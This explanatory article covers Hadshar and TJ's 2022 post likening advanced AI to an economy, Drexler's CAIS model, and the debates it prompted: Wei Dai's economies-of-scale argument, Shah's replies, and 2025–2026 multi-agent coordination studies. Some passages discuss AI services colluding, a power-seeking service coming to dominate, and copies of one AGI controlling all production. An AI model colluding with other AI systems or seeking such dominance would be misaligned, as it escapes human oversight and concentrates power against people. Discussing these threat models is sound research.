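# "The economy as an analogy for advanced AI systems": the 2022 post by Rose Hadshar and TJ

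## What the post proposes, and the model of AI it explains

"The economy as an analogy for advanced AI systems" is a short essay by Rose Hadshar and TJ, who posts as particlemania. LessWrong's index *AI Services (CAIS)* lists its date as 15 November 2022. It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-running interest in AI risk, and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for research on making AI systems do what people want. Hadshar and TJ suggest picturing very capable AI as an economy, in which many specialised producers supply one another and the public. The more usual picture is of one rational agent, a system that chooses its actions to achieve its own goals. They use the analogy to introduce Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model that Eric Drexler set out at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

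Hadshar and TJ found Drexler's forty-section report hard to take in as a whole, and the existing summaries brief and partial. Richard Ngo wrote one of these summaries, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after talking with Drexler over several months. He thought the ideas were important but doubted many of the conclusions. Hadshar and TJ looked for what they call a generative intuition, a simple thought that would show a reader why someone might come to believe something like CAIS, rather than trying to write a better summary. According to *Some comments on the CAIS paradigm*, the introduction to the series that begins with this post, TJ did the original thinking, mostly in 2020 and 2021, and Hadshar joined in 2022 to help write it up.

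### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler was answering an older idea. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), explored a version in which a single system improves itself while also acting in the world. Hadshar and TJ summarise the worry that a capable enough system will pursue certain intermediate goals whatever its final goal is, including becoming more intelligent, and so will keep redesigning itself.

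A formal idea of rationality lies behind this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising expected utility. It picks the available action *a* with the largest Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*), where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* given that action and U(*o*) is the value the agent assigns to that outcome. Drexler points out that the conditions demand less than people tend to assume. A system that acts only once satisfies them trivially, since it makes no second choice that could contradict the first.

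Drexler starts from how people make AI. They divide research and development into tasks such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips, none of which requires universal competence. If advances in AI allow people to automate human tasks bit by bit, and the unautomated parts of AI research are human tasks, then those advances will automate AI research too. AI progress would then speed up further progress, perhaps very quickly, without any system having to rewrite itself. Such a research process could produce a self-modifying agent, but he sees no reason why it would need one as a component.

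In Drexler's account, the process mostly produces services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. This definition leaves out some intelligent behaviour. An autonomous system might serve no external client, and for that case Drexler keeps the vocabulary of goals and utility functions. The definition on LessWrong adds that an AI service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time, whereas an agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI) pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

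Translation is Drexler's main example. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job would still be to turn one text into another. He argues that optimising it harder for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge towards translating, leaving none for making plans about the world. The model also includes agents, as one kind of product. A self-driving car acts in the world, but its job is limited to reaching an address, and it need not contain the systems that developed it. Developers can pool data from a whole fleet, train an improved version centrally and send it out to the cars.

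The collection of services is general because it includes services that build new ones, so no individual service has to be general. Drexler describes this capacity as "not itself a thing or an agent, but a pool of functionality". In his sketch of how it might work, all possible tasks are laid out in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and each service covers a region of that space, like a tile. A request that lands on a tile goes to that service, while a request that lands in a gap goes to a slower, more resource-intensive layer of systems, which train or design a new service to fill it. Such a collection could take on an indefinitely wide range of work, so Drexler treats the "comprehensive" in CAIS as equivalent to the "general" in AGI.

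Drexler devotes a section to arguing that a pool of highly capable services is not the same thing as one powerful agent. There is no canonical way to add up the utilities of several agents, so a system of rational parts need not maximise anything as a whole. Services can compete for the same job, or one can criticise what another proposes. A client who distrusts one service can consult its rival, which would be impossible if the two were really a single entity. An economy is similar, in that its people and firms pursue goals but it has no overall goal. Drexler grants that a collection of services *need not* behave as one agent but still could. He regards the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour as a real concern, finds no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects people to build AGI agents eventually unless somebody actively prevents it.

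The report also dates from before general-purpose models became dominant. Matthew Barnett later criticized it in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* for neglecting foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

### The analogy, step by step

Hadshar and TJ define an economy as an abstraction for all production, distribution, trade and consumption of goods and services. People want the economy to serve human needs and preferences, which it does to some extent, and they want the same from advanced AI. So if the world gets AI right, AI systems will have much the same function as the economy. Either way, AI will probably become so entangled with the economy that the two may be hard to tell apart. Hadshar and TJ conclude that it is reasonable to picture advanced AI as an economy and to use knowledge of economic dynamics to reason about the forces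 that might shape AI.

Several of these steps are about what people want. For example, the claim that AI ought to serve human needs would hold even if every AI system failed to. The claim that the economy partly succeeds is an observation about the present. The step about entanglement is the only forecast, and the only step that covers worlds where AI goes badly.

The wishes alone do not support the conclusion, because things with the same purpose often work differently inside. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), a paper on organising computer systems as markets, Drexler and Mark Miller contrast the command economy, where a central plan directs production, with the market economy, where prices guide many local decisions. Both exist to supply people with goods. A single superintelligent agent that took good care of everyone would be the AI equivalent of a command economy, and it would fit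 the purpose that Hadshar and TJ state just as well as a marketplace of services would.

Entanglement gives firmer support. If developers live by selling AI, then costs, competitors and customers will influence which systems they build, and economics can help explain how. But something can belong to an economy without being organised like one. Firms, for example, make little use of prices internally. Miller and Drexler take up a question that the economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937, which is why firms exist if prices coordinate production so well. Following Coase, they answer that trading has overheads (finding a supplier, negotiating, keeping accounts, establishing trust) and that a firm avoids many of them by giving instructions. An AI system could likewise be at the centre of world trade and still be a single undivided system internally. To argue that AI will be structured like an economy,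 Hadshar and TJ need a further premise, that specialised systems working together are cheaper than one system that learns to do everything. They take it from the economics of specialisation.

With that premise in place, the main correspondences are these:

| In the economy | In the AI picture |
|---|---|
| A firm or public body that supplies a specialised service | An AI service that works on one piece of a larger task |
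| A global monopoly that supplies everything | A single superintelligent agent |
| Consumers | Humans in the end, and other AI services along the way |
| Governments that regulate harmful side effects | Security services that validate, monitor and audit other systems |

The monopoly matches the single agent less closely than it seems to. A company that supplied the whole world with everything would still employ millions of specialists and have departments that disagreed. It is like the single agent in that its customers have no alternative.

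The row on consumers replaces the principal-agent relationship from economics. A principal wants something done, and an agent does it on the principal's behalf but may have other aims or know things the principal does not. An agent in this sense is a representative, who need not maximise anything. Someone who pictures AI systems as rational agents will naturally cast humans as the principals and worry about disloyal representatives. In CAIS the natural roles are buyer and supplier, and most suppliers sell to other suppliers. Hadshar and TJ are unsure how much the change matters, since at some level of abstraction each relationship may reduce to the other. They think it could help with problems that involve many people and many AI systems, and they count this among the two most important uses of the analogy. The other concerns intelligence explosions, which in the economic analogy look like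 continuous reinvestment in research and development across a whole industry.

### The 1988 precursor and the authors' own caveats

Hadshar and TJ call such intuitions imprecise and say that others also lead to CAIS. In a footnote they quote the researcher Jan Kulveit, who traces Drexler's outlook to engineering, physics and a feeling for continuity, and finds the theory of agents closer to mathematics and discrete symbols. They take no position on whether anyone held the self-improving-agent view exactly as they describe it. Citing the 1988 paper, they say they believe economics was one source of Drexler's thinking, but they do not say it was the main one.

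In their paper, Miller and Drexler proposed "agoric" software, named after the Greek *agora*, a meeting and market place. Programs would pay for processor time and memory, charge one another for services and pass the costs along to the final user. Miller and Drexler acknowledged that the concrete parallels are rough. Memory is a bit like land, processor time is like labour or perhaps fuel, and a software object might correspond to a worker, a manager or a firm. Some of the differences they list are large. A computer can copy a specialised worker almost instantly and dismiss it without distressing anyone, and a rule inside a computer can make an action impossible, whereas human law can only punish it. They also warned that analogy alone could not justify computational markets, because human markets have intelligent participants and early software objects would be far simpler. That gap has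 narrowed, since the objects in Drexler's later model are not simple. The difference in copying remains, and it matters to any argument based on how *people* divide up their work.

A passage headed "The marketplace of mind" comes closest to CAIS. Miller and Drexler suggest judging a society's intelligence as a tester judges a person's, by the range of goals set by others that it can achieve, and how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. By that measure, human society may be the most intelligent system known, even though it typically has no goals as a whole. They infer that a system can be intelligent without individuality, consciousness or will. Drexler's 2019 report, published thirty-one years later, makes much the same distinction, using neural networks as examples.

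The 1988 and 2019 works describe different ways of coordinating the system. In the 1988 work, programs coordinate through prices, which reflect the rest of the system's demand for what each program uses and makes. In the 2019 sketch of task space, the system matches requests to services by numerical similarity, as a shopping site matches queries to products. Drexler presents this as a likely mechanism and does not rule out others. Still, CAIS resembles an economy more closely in its division of labour than in its means of coordination. Much of what economists know is about prices, and those lessons apply to AI services only where something serves the same function as a price.

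### Reception and the missing second part

The post drew little response. In June 2026 LessWrong listed it with 28 points and no comments, compared with 123 points and 77 comments for Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of Drexler's report. Hadshar and TJ refer in the text to a part 2, but the series still has only one entry. They meant to use part 2 to discuss the points on which the analogy most needed defending: whether a system might, past some threshold of ability, suddenly gain from doing many different things itself, and whether the case for specialisation holds at every level of intelligence.

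The closest thing to a sequel is TJ's August 2023 essay, *Paradigms and Theory Choice in AI*, which grew partly out of the same work on CAIS and out of conversations with Hadshar in late 2022. TJ sorts the criticisms of CAIS that alignment researchers had raised in discussions in 2019 and 2020. Some researchers argued that a well-integrated population of services will produce agents anyway, through collusion or because one power-seeking service comes to dominate. Others thought that CAIS only moves the hard part of the safety problem into the services that guard the rest or develop new ones. TJ treats these as separate questions, since services might well grow into an agent and still be easier to make safe along the way, in which case the resulting agent would be safe. The remaining criticism is based on the same economic way of thinking but leads to the opposite forecast. Agents may be able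 to do valuable things that no attainable collection of services can do, or do the same things with fewer resources, and then there will always be money in building them.

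## Why an economy has many firms, and whether AI would follow

No global monopoly supplies everything in the human economy, and no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP, as Hadshar noted in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In the 2022 post, Hadshar and TJ say this is because specialisation is efficient, and they expect many AI services for the same reason. A family business would do badly if it tried to manufacture its own smartphones, and large companies would waste effort if each hired engineers to build its own internet search engine.

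Hadshar and TJ also describe economies of scope, which favour one firm doing several things. The owner of a petrol station has already paid for the building and the staff, so selling snacks there costs little extra. A factory that makes women's shoes can add a men's line cheaply. These savings are local. If they extended across the whole economy, Hadshar and TJ argue, there would be a global monopoly. There isn't one partly because coordination costs grow with the size of an organisation, and at some point sharing information through prices becomes cheaper than passing it through a central office. Drexler makes the equivalent claim about AI services.

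Specialisation alone cannot support this conclusion, because a monopoly can employ specialists too, just as a single car maker employs welders, accountants and lawyers. The argument must also explain why specialists end up in different organisations, and that explanation has to come from coordination costs.

### The economic roots

Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that firms exist because trading is costly, which raises the question of why one big firm does not carry out all production. His main answer was that management has diminishing returns. Each extra transaction costs more to organise than the last, especially when the work is varied or spread over many places. Overstretched managers also make more mistakes about where to use people and materials. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or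 having another firm organise it.

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) explains why a central office struggles to plan an economy even when its staff are competent. Much useful knowledge is about a particular time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a ship sailing half empty, and it gets lost when officials turn it into statistics. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone collecting it centrally. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them need to know what happened.

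Coase was mainly concerned with the limits of managers, and Hayek with knowledge scattered among many people, so neither argument depends on employees being selfish.

### When it pays to join two tasks

A simple condition brings these forces together. Let C(A) and C(B) be the costs of two specialists who each do one task, and C(A,B) the cost of one producer doing both. T is the cost of dealing between separate units, and K is the extra cost of coordinating both tasks inside one unit. Joining the tasks pays when

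C(A) + C(B) + T > C(A,B) + K

Economies of scope are the savings from producing A and B together, C(A) + C(B) − C(A,B). Joining is worthwhile when these savings, plus the trading costs avoided, exceed the extra cost of internal coordination. The figures below are invented, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Situation | Separate | Joint | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| C(A) = 60, C(B) = 40, C(A,B) = 90, T = 5, K = 20 | 105 | 110 | Separate |
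| AI cuts K to 2 | 105 | 92 | Joint |
| AI also cuts T to 0 | 100 | 92 | Joint |
| Specialists cut their own costs to 50 and 35 | 85 | 92 | Separate |

Someone who knows only that AI resembles an economy cannot tell which of these costs will fall most. Coase had the same difficulty with the telephone. He expected it to enlarge firms by reducing the cost of managing at a distance. In a footnote, he added that most inventions also change the cost of using the market, and that firms would shrink if the telephone reduced that cost more than the cost of managing.

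The last row also assumes that the joint producer cannot copy the specialists' improvements. If it could run both their methods side by side, its costs would be at most 85 plus 2 for coordination, and its disadvantage would shrink from 7 to 2. Copying methods is slow and expensive for a human firm, but it may be easy for software. In that case, K and T would matter more than the specialists' skill.

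### Wei Dai's objection

Three years before the analogy post, Wei Dai, a regular writer on AI risk, argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AI could remove most of K. Dai starts from the many industries where size already brings savings. Large firms can spread fixed costs over more sales, and some networks become more useful as they grow. Merging monopolies from different industries would also save something. A monopolist normally charges more than a product costs to make, so some customers who would have paid the cost go without. Two merged monopolies could supply each other at cost. Companies still stop growing, because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. As a rough illustration, ten people form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred people form 4,950.

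Dai thinks much of this cost arises because people want different things. Employers pay for monitoring and audits because their employees have aims of their own. People also hide what they know. A monopolist that knew the most each customer would pay could charge a penny less and never lose a worthwhile sale, but customers would name a low figure if asked. If a company's workers were all copies of one AGI, each trying to do what the chief executive wants, one copy could ask another for information and believe the answer. The copies wouldn't need an explicit utility function for this, as long as they all served the same person.

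Such a company could grow far larger than any today. Dai saw no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI should not control everything. Some countries might foresee this, nationalise their productive resources and put them under a single AGI that answered to a leader or a small group. They could then outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

In a later comment, Dai compared AGI with emulations, computer copies of particular human brains, which Carl Shulman had discussed in an earlier paper. If a manager gave each job to the emulation best at it, the workforce would again have many different values. Copies of an AGI could probably specialise in different jobs and still share the same values. Dai can therefore accept what Hadshar and TJ say about specialisation and still reject their conclusion, since the specialists could all be parts of one system.

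### The exchange with Rohin Shah

Shah, who had summarised Drexler's report earlier that year, debated the argument with Dai in the comments. He found it compelling for human-level AGI that people could align with an individual's intentions, but he thought communication would still be difficult. When he worked at large companies, his aims had not clashed with theirs, but the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand easily. Loyal copies with different information or skills might have the same difficulty.

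Economists recognise both kinds of cost. In *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, Garicano and Prat (2011) distinguish between research on motivating people with different objectives and research on coordinating people with limited cognitive capacity. They call the coordination research less developed. Dai's copies would solve the motivation problem. Shah and Hayek were concerned with coordination, where economics offers less help in predicting how large an AI-run firm could grow.

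Dai answered Shah with a thought experiment from the economist Robin Hanson. In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, Hanson compares a dozen independent firms with the same dozen units run as divisions of one company. Each division keeps its own accounts, its manager has the same incentives as the head of an independent firm, and investors can buy stock that tracks its results. The chief executive steps in only for the rare gains from coordinating the divisions. This company should seemingly be no less efficient than the separate firms, yet Hanson reports that the largest firms do seem too big. He suspects that such a structure is possible but that chief executives won't choose it, partly because one with so little to do would deserve less pay.

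If Hanson is right, AI managers with no pay or status to protect would remove the obstacle, which supports Dai's argument. But Hanson also lists four handicaps of large firms that the economist Oliver Williamson identified, and some of them have little to do with selfishness. For example, employees struggle to see the purpose of their work, and information becomes distorted as it passes through layers of hierarchy.

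Shah worried that the divisions would no longer compete with other firms and would survive or fail together, so the company would lose the information that individual firms' failures provide in a market. Dai replied that headquarters could still shut down a division whose losses exceeded its value to the rest of the company. Shah accepted this, explaining that he had imagined each division as a monopoly in its field, with no alternative to switch to. By the end, Shah was more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than the other costs. Dai was still uncertain, because Hanson had written that even perfectly matched values are consistent with quite poor coordination. Dai asked Hanson what the other factors were and got no answer.

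Shah also suggested that the argument would not apply to CAIS. Developers would optimise each service for a particular task, so there would probably be principal-agent problems *between* services. Dai agreed, and took this as another reason to expect competition to push the world from CAIS towards AGI. He disputed Drexler's claim that strongly self-modifying agents would lose their usefulness once CAIS existed. Dai thought such an agent would improve faster than a collection of services with the same resources, because conflicting aims would not slow it down. Shah had never found Drexler's claim very convincing. He thought the main argument for CAIS was that it seemed technically easier to build. Shah's and Dai's positions are compatible, since services could arrive first and a single system could displace them later.

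The services that monitor and audit other services in Drexler's model are a partial answer to Dai. If they worked without using many resources, they would reduce the losses between specialists, and T would fall along with K. Dai's argument shows why K might fall a long way, but its conclusion also depends on T staying high.

### Law and politics

Firms also stay separate for reasons other than efficiency. Shah pointed out that monopolies often want to merge today and the law prevents them. Dai suggested that such laws exist partly because oversized companies make a country less efficient, and that countries would face pressure to allow these companies if AI made them more efficient. Dai added that many people simply fear concentrated power and would continue to. Both were unsure whether merger law would cover monopolies in unrelated industries, since these do not compete with one another,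 and Shah said he would want to ask a lawyer or social scientist.

Shah thought a government was more likely than a company to centralise an economy in this way, but he doubted that competition would force governments to do it. He argued that a country with a less efficient economy survives unless somebody conquers it, so nothing like natural selection is at work. Dai answered that such a country would lose resources and bargaining power, and that leaders and voters both want power and prestige. Dai pointed out that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy looked as though it might outperform theirs, but conceded that this was also a warning against predicting the future from theory. The example is awkward for Dai's argument because those people also expected a single controller to be more efficient.

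If the law is part of the reason there is no global monopoly, the lack of one is weaker evidence that specialisation is efficient. Hanson thinks the law matters less than people suppose. His *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a response to Drexler's report, says most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to become huge. Firms do better to make things themselves when the work needs tight coordination with their main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract for it. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Some regulation even favours large firms, for example by taxing exchanges between firms but not within them. Hanson complains that people who worry about AI too readily dismiss this history. But much of the history comes from firms staffed by humans, and Dai's argument is about what happens when AIs replace them.

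### Tools, agents and a possible threshold

Hadshar and TJ apply the same reasoning to an older dispute about whether tool AIs will tend to become agents. A tool AI gives answers or performs a set function, and a person decides what to do with the result. An agent AI acts by itself. Many writers argue that tools will tend to become agents, because a system that can act without waiting for a person is more useful. Hadshar and TJ reply on behalf of CAIS that this may be so, but adding agency also takes resources. Drexler expects that dividing up a task and coordinating with other systems will usually take fewer resources than making one system more of an agent.

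The delay from keeping people involved weakens his argument. Hanson quotes Peter McCluskey, a reviewer of Drexler's report, on curing cancer. Drexler wants humans to break the goal into narrower ones and check that each is compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guesses that this would delay a cure by hours or perhaps months, compared with giving the whole problem to an agent. He could not think of a realistic case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but he found this one close enough to be unsettling. Human checks between services are part of T, so T cannot fall to zero while people insist on them.

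Hadshar and TJ concede another possible response, that above some threshold of capability, a system might suddenly gain economies of scope that were previously out of reach. C(A,B) in the cost condition would then drop. If it fell from 90 to 70 in the last row of the table, the joint system would cost 72, against 85 for the specialists. In his comments on Drexler, Ngo gave a reason this might happen: if many services need similar faculties, it is probably more efficient to unify them.

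The human economy offers little evidence about such a threshold. A surgeon who also wants to be a lawyer must train for years, and can practise only one profession at a time. These limits help to explain why human economies of scope are local, but an AI system that learns quickly and runs as many copies might not share them.

### Hadshar's later reply

Hadshar returned to economies of scale after writing her profile on power concentration, which 80,000 Hours published in April 2025 and updated that December. A reader told her she had left out Dai's argument, which the reader considered the most important one about economic dominance. She replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the point was "big if true" and that she had not been tracking it when she wrote the profile.

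She was fairly unsure that it was right, partly because of Drexler's case for specialised systems and partly because of the current state of AI development. She also objected to the form of the argument. The difficulty of coordinating humans is one limit on size, but removing it does not make economies of scale infinite, because other trade-offs may appear at larger sizes. She expected a single system to be less creative and innovative, and to run a higher risk of correlated failures, where every copy has the same weakness.

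Citing Drexler does not help much here, because Dai disputes his claim about specialisation. The point about correlated failure is new, and it can be added to the cost condition as an expected loss. Suppose AI has cut K to 2 and T to 0, so that the joint system costs 92 and the separate ones cost 100. If using one system everywhere adds a 2% chance of a failure costing 500, the expected loss is 10, which raises the cost of the joint system to 102 and makes it the more expensive choice. A company might still choose it if other people would bear most of the damage.

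Hadshar added that even if Dai is right, economies of scale lead to extreme concentration of power only when combined with a big gap in capabilities. If many countries have similarly powerful AI, each can work out that a single system would serve it best, so there is no reason for any one country to pull ahead. This is a good reply if every country is willing to centralise, but in Dai's scenario some refuse for political reasons and fall behind even though their AI is just as capable. If every country did centralise, there would be a handful of very large systems rather than a marketplace of specialised services.

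## What general-purpose models and automated research show

By 2026 a few general-purpose models were translating, writing software and analysing company accounts, work that Drexler had expected many separately built services to do. Whether this counts against the economic analogy depends on what "one system" means. Hadshar and TJ's analogy also suggests that AI will improve through research across a whole industry rather than through one agent that redesigns itself, and some evidence on this had appeared by late 2026.

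### Three senses of "one system"

Someone who asks whether AI will be one system or many may be asking whether the same trained model does all the work, whether one firm owns it, or whether all the running copies act towards one goal. The answers can differ:

| Case | Same trained model? | One owner? | One goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival airlines build booking assistants on the same developer's model | Yes | Yes, the developer | No |
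| Many companies download an open model and adapt it | Yes, at the start | No | No |
| One company runs separate systems for translation and for driving | No | Yes | No |
| A client uses models from several developers on one project | No | No | Yes, for that project |
| Copies of one AGI staff Dai's giant company | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sharing a trained model saves training costs, which is an economy of scope. Ownership determines who earns the profits and who can withdraw the model. Neither sharing nor ownership turns copies of the model into the single agent that Drexler was arguing against. To become one, the copies would need a common goal, which would also remove the conflicts of interest in Dai's argument.

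### Barnett, Kokotajlo and Drexler in 2023

Barnett's 2023 criticism was about the shared model. He took Drexler's report to mean that developers would train a new model for each task, using as little computing power as they could, though he granted that Drexler may not have intended this. On this reading, automation would spread slowly from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive.

Barnett thought this would be very wasteful once training became expensive. In his example, a developer can automate any one task from scratch for $1 trillion, or spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. The first task costs the same either way, but a hundred tasks would cost $100 trillion separately and only about $1.1 trillion with the general model.

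Hadshar and TJ had reasoned that economies of scope must be local, since otherwise there would be a global monopoly. In training, however, these economies seem to extend across most of what a model can learn. Barnett inferred that automation might come in one large lump, contrary to what Hanson expected, and that only a few firms could afford to make the leading models. He still expected some specialisation in use, because general models cost more to run. A company could shrink a model used only for translation, but might keep a model that does a chief executive's job as general as possible.

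Barnett also credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge system that acts as a unit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, disputed this in the comments. He thought AI was moving towards a unified system and had already moved a long way since 2019. The copies of ChatGPT had the same memories from training and, apart from the influence of prompts, the same values. When OpenAI upgraded the model, every copy changed. He argued that people deny a system is a single agent to point out possible factions and power struggles inside it, and he saw little that could set these copies against one another. He said that the modular world Drexler described had not arrived, and that there were instead three big laboratories with three big models.

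Barnett replied that GPT-4 was general but not unified. Its copies did not plan together or pursue long-term aims, so he still considered it a bounded service of the kind Drexler had in mind. He added that human assistants are generalists too, and people still divide up their work. Kokotajlo answered that selling the model as a service was a business strategy and that the trend was towards agents, whose goals he expected to come increasingly from training rather than from prompts. He agreed that millions of adapted models owned by different companies would somewhat resemble Drexler's forecast, but he did not expect that to happen.

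Drexler reviewed his own report the same year. He wrote that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model still fitted quite well. He had imagined specialised systems, but now a single technology could translate, summarise and write code. Developers still gave it particular roles through further training or prompts, so he concluded that "generality facilitates specialization". He admitted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" weakened his argument that such an agent would be more complex than a set of services.

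This defence is consistent with Drexler's 2019 example of a translation system that has broad knowledge but only translates. It gives less support to Hadshar and TJ's argument from efficiency. A family business buys smartphones because the manufacturer can do something the family can't. Two copies of a model with different prompts have the same abilities, so neither has that advantage over the other.

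Since 2023, developers have turned their models into agents that use tools and carry out long tasks, as Kokotajlo expected. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell the strongest general models, and other companies build specialised products on top of them, including coding assistants. Barnett and Kokotajlo were therefore both right about the shared model, and only a few companies own the frontier models. The question about goals is still open. Copies in competing products work for different customers, which supports Barnett, but ordinary commercial use also gives them few occasions to act together, so the fact that they haven't is weak evidence about what more capable agents would do.

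### What it costs to coordinate a team of agents

Even when one model can do every part of a job, several copies might do it better by dividing it up. Experiments on such teams measure coordination costs directly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the members work alone and a final step combines their answers without checking them against each other.
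- In a centralised team, an orchestrator divides up the task and reviews the results.
- In a decentralised team, the members debate as equals.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct contact between members.

They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks, and eight of the models on two more, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same limit on total steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two of the teams. On the financial tasks, for example, the centralised team raised the rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

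| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Across all the tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis suited teams because agents could work on its parts in parallel. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations. Crafting steps have to happen in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because the recipe lookup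 was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

The teams also had to spend effort on communication. Kim and colleagues measured a coordination overhead, relative to the single agent, of 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised ones, 285% for centralised ones and 515% for hybrids. Selfishness is unlikely to explain this overhead, because the members of each team ran on the same model and worked on the same task. In his dispute with Dai, Shah had predicted that even loyal copies would find it hard to communicate, and here they did. Removing conflicts of interest would therefore not be enough to bring K, the cost of coordination inside one organisation, close to zero.

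Teams may become less useful as models improve. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. But on the office tasks, where the single agent was well above that level, decentralised teams still outperformed it by 5.6%. The models date from 2025, and their successors may coordinate better.

A team can look good simply because it does more computing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens, the units of text a model generates while reasoning. On questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or beat the teams. Their explanation comes from information theory. If an agent writes a message M using only its evidence X, the message cannot contain more information about the answer Y than the evidence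 did:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

A single agent that uses X perfectly therefore loses no information, while a team may lose some each time one member summarises its work for another. Real models use long inputs imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when this problem is severe enough or when the teams can use more computation.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for the same problem. Many had compared a team with one attempt by one agent. A fairer comparison is with a majority vote over several answers that the same model produces independently. Of 123 comparisons in which the team beat a single attempt, 53 showed no advantage over such a vote. In results from Choi and colleagues (2025), a single attempt averaged 67.0%, a debate among five agents 71.5% and a vote over five separate answers 74.7%. The vote also used less computing than the debate.

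Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also calculates how the cost of a debate grows. If *n* agents debate for *d* rounds and read each other's latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

*nd* + (*d* − 1) · *n*(*n* − 1) · *r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With *r* at one half, two rounds among five agents cost as much as 20 separate answers, and two rounds among ten agents cost as much as 65. The *n*(*n* − 1) term comes from everyone reading everyone else. An orchestrator avoids much of that reading but can become a bottleneck.

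Communication can add information only if some agents know things that others don't. Hayek's case for markets also starts from scattered knowledge. Copies of a model that all receive the same prompt have no such knowledge to pool. Agents that do know different things must still share what they know and interpret it correctly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent a different part of the evidence, debate between agents using one open model scored below random guessing among four options.

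Good evidence also supports dividing work. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of when teams help, cites a system that completed a million-step task without errors by splitting it into single steps. In the model, an agent's chance of failure depends on how much text it must attend to, so a narrow assignment can make each step more reliable.

All these results are more about how work is organised than how an industry is organised. Kim and colleagues varied how agents communicated but not what they had learned to do, and a single company could own every agent in the experiment. Their results support Hadshar and TJ's claim that the best division of labour depends on costs, but do not show whether specialists will belong to separate firms.

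### Improvement as reinvestment

In Hadshar and TJ's economic version of an intelligence explosion, many services share the work that the older picture gives to a single agent that keeps rewriting itself. One service might generate training data, another might search for better algorithms, and a third might test the results. Developers use these services to build better ones, which speed up the next round of research. This can happen without any service having the goal of making its successor better.

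Either process can accelerate without limit, at least on paper. Let A be the capability of AI, and suppose that progress depends on it as

dA/dt = cA^p

where *c* and *p* are positive constants. If *p* is 1, capability grows exponentially. If *p* is greater than 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and A would become infinite in a finite time unless something such as a shortage of chips intervened. If *p* is less than 1, the growth rate falls. The equation is the same whether A describes one agent or the combined research services of an industry.

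The early evidence looked more like reinvestment. Drexler noted in 2023 that developers were already using language models to produce training data for other language models. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Barnett expected AI to assist human researchers and gradually make them unnecessary. He thought this was more likely than a neural network modifying parts of itself during training, as in a 2017 scenario by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that Kokotajlo had praised.

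METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, later examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team worked for 11 weeks, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lets outsiders check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative.

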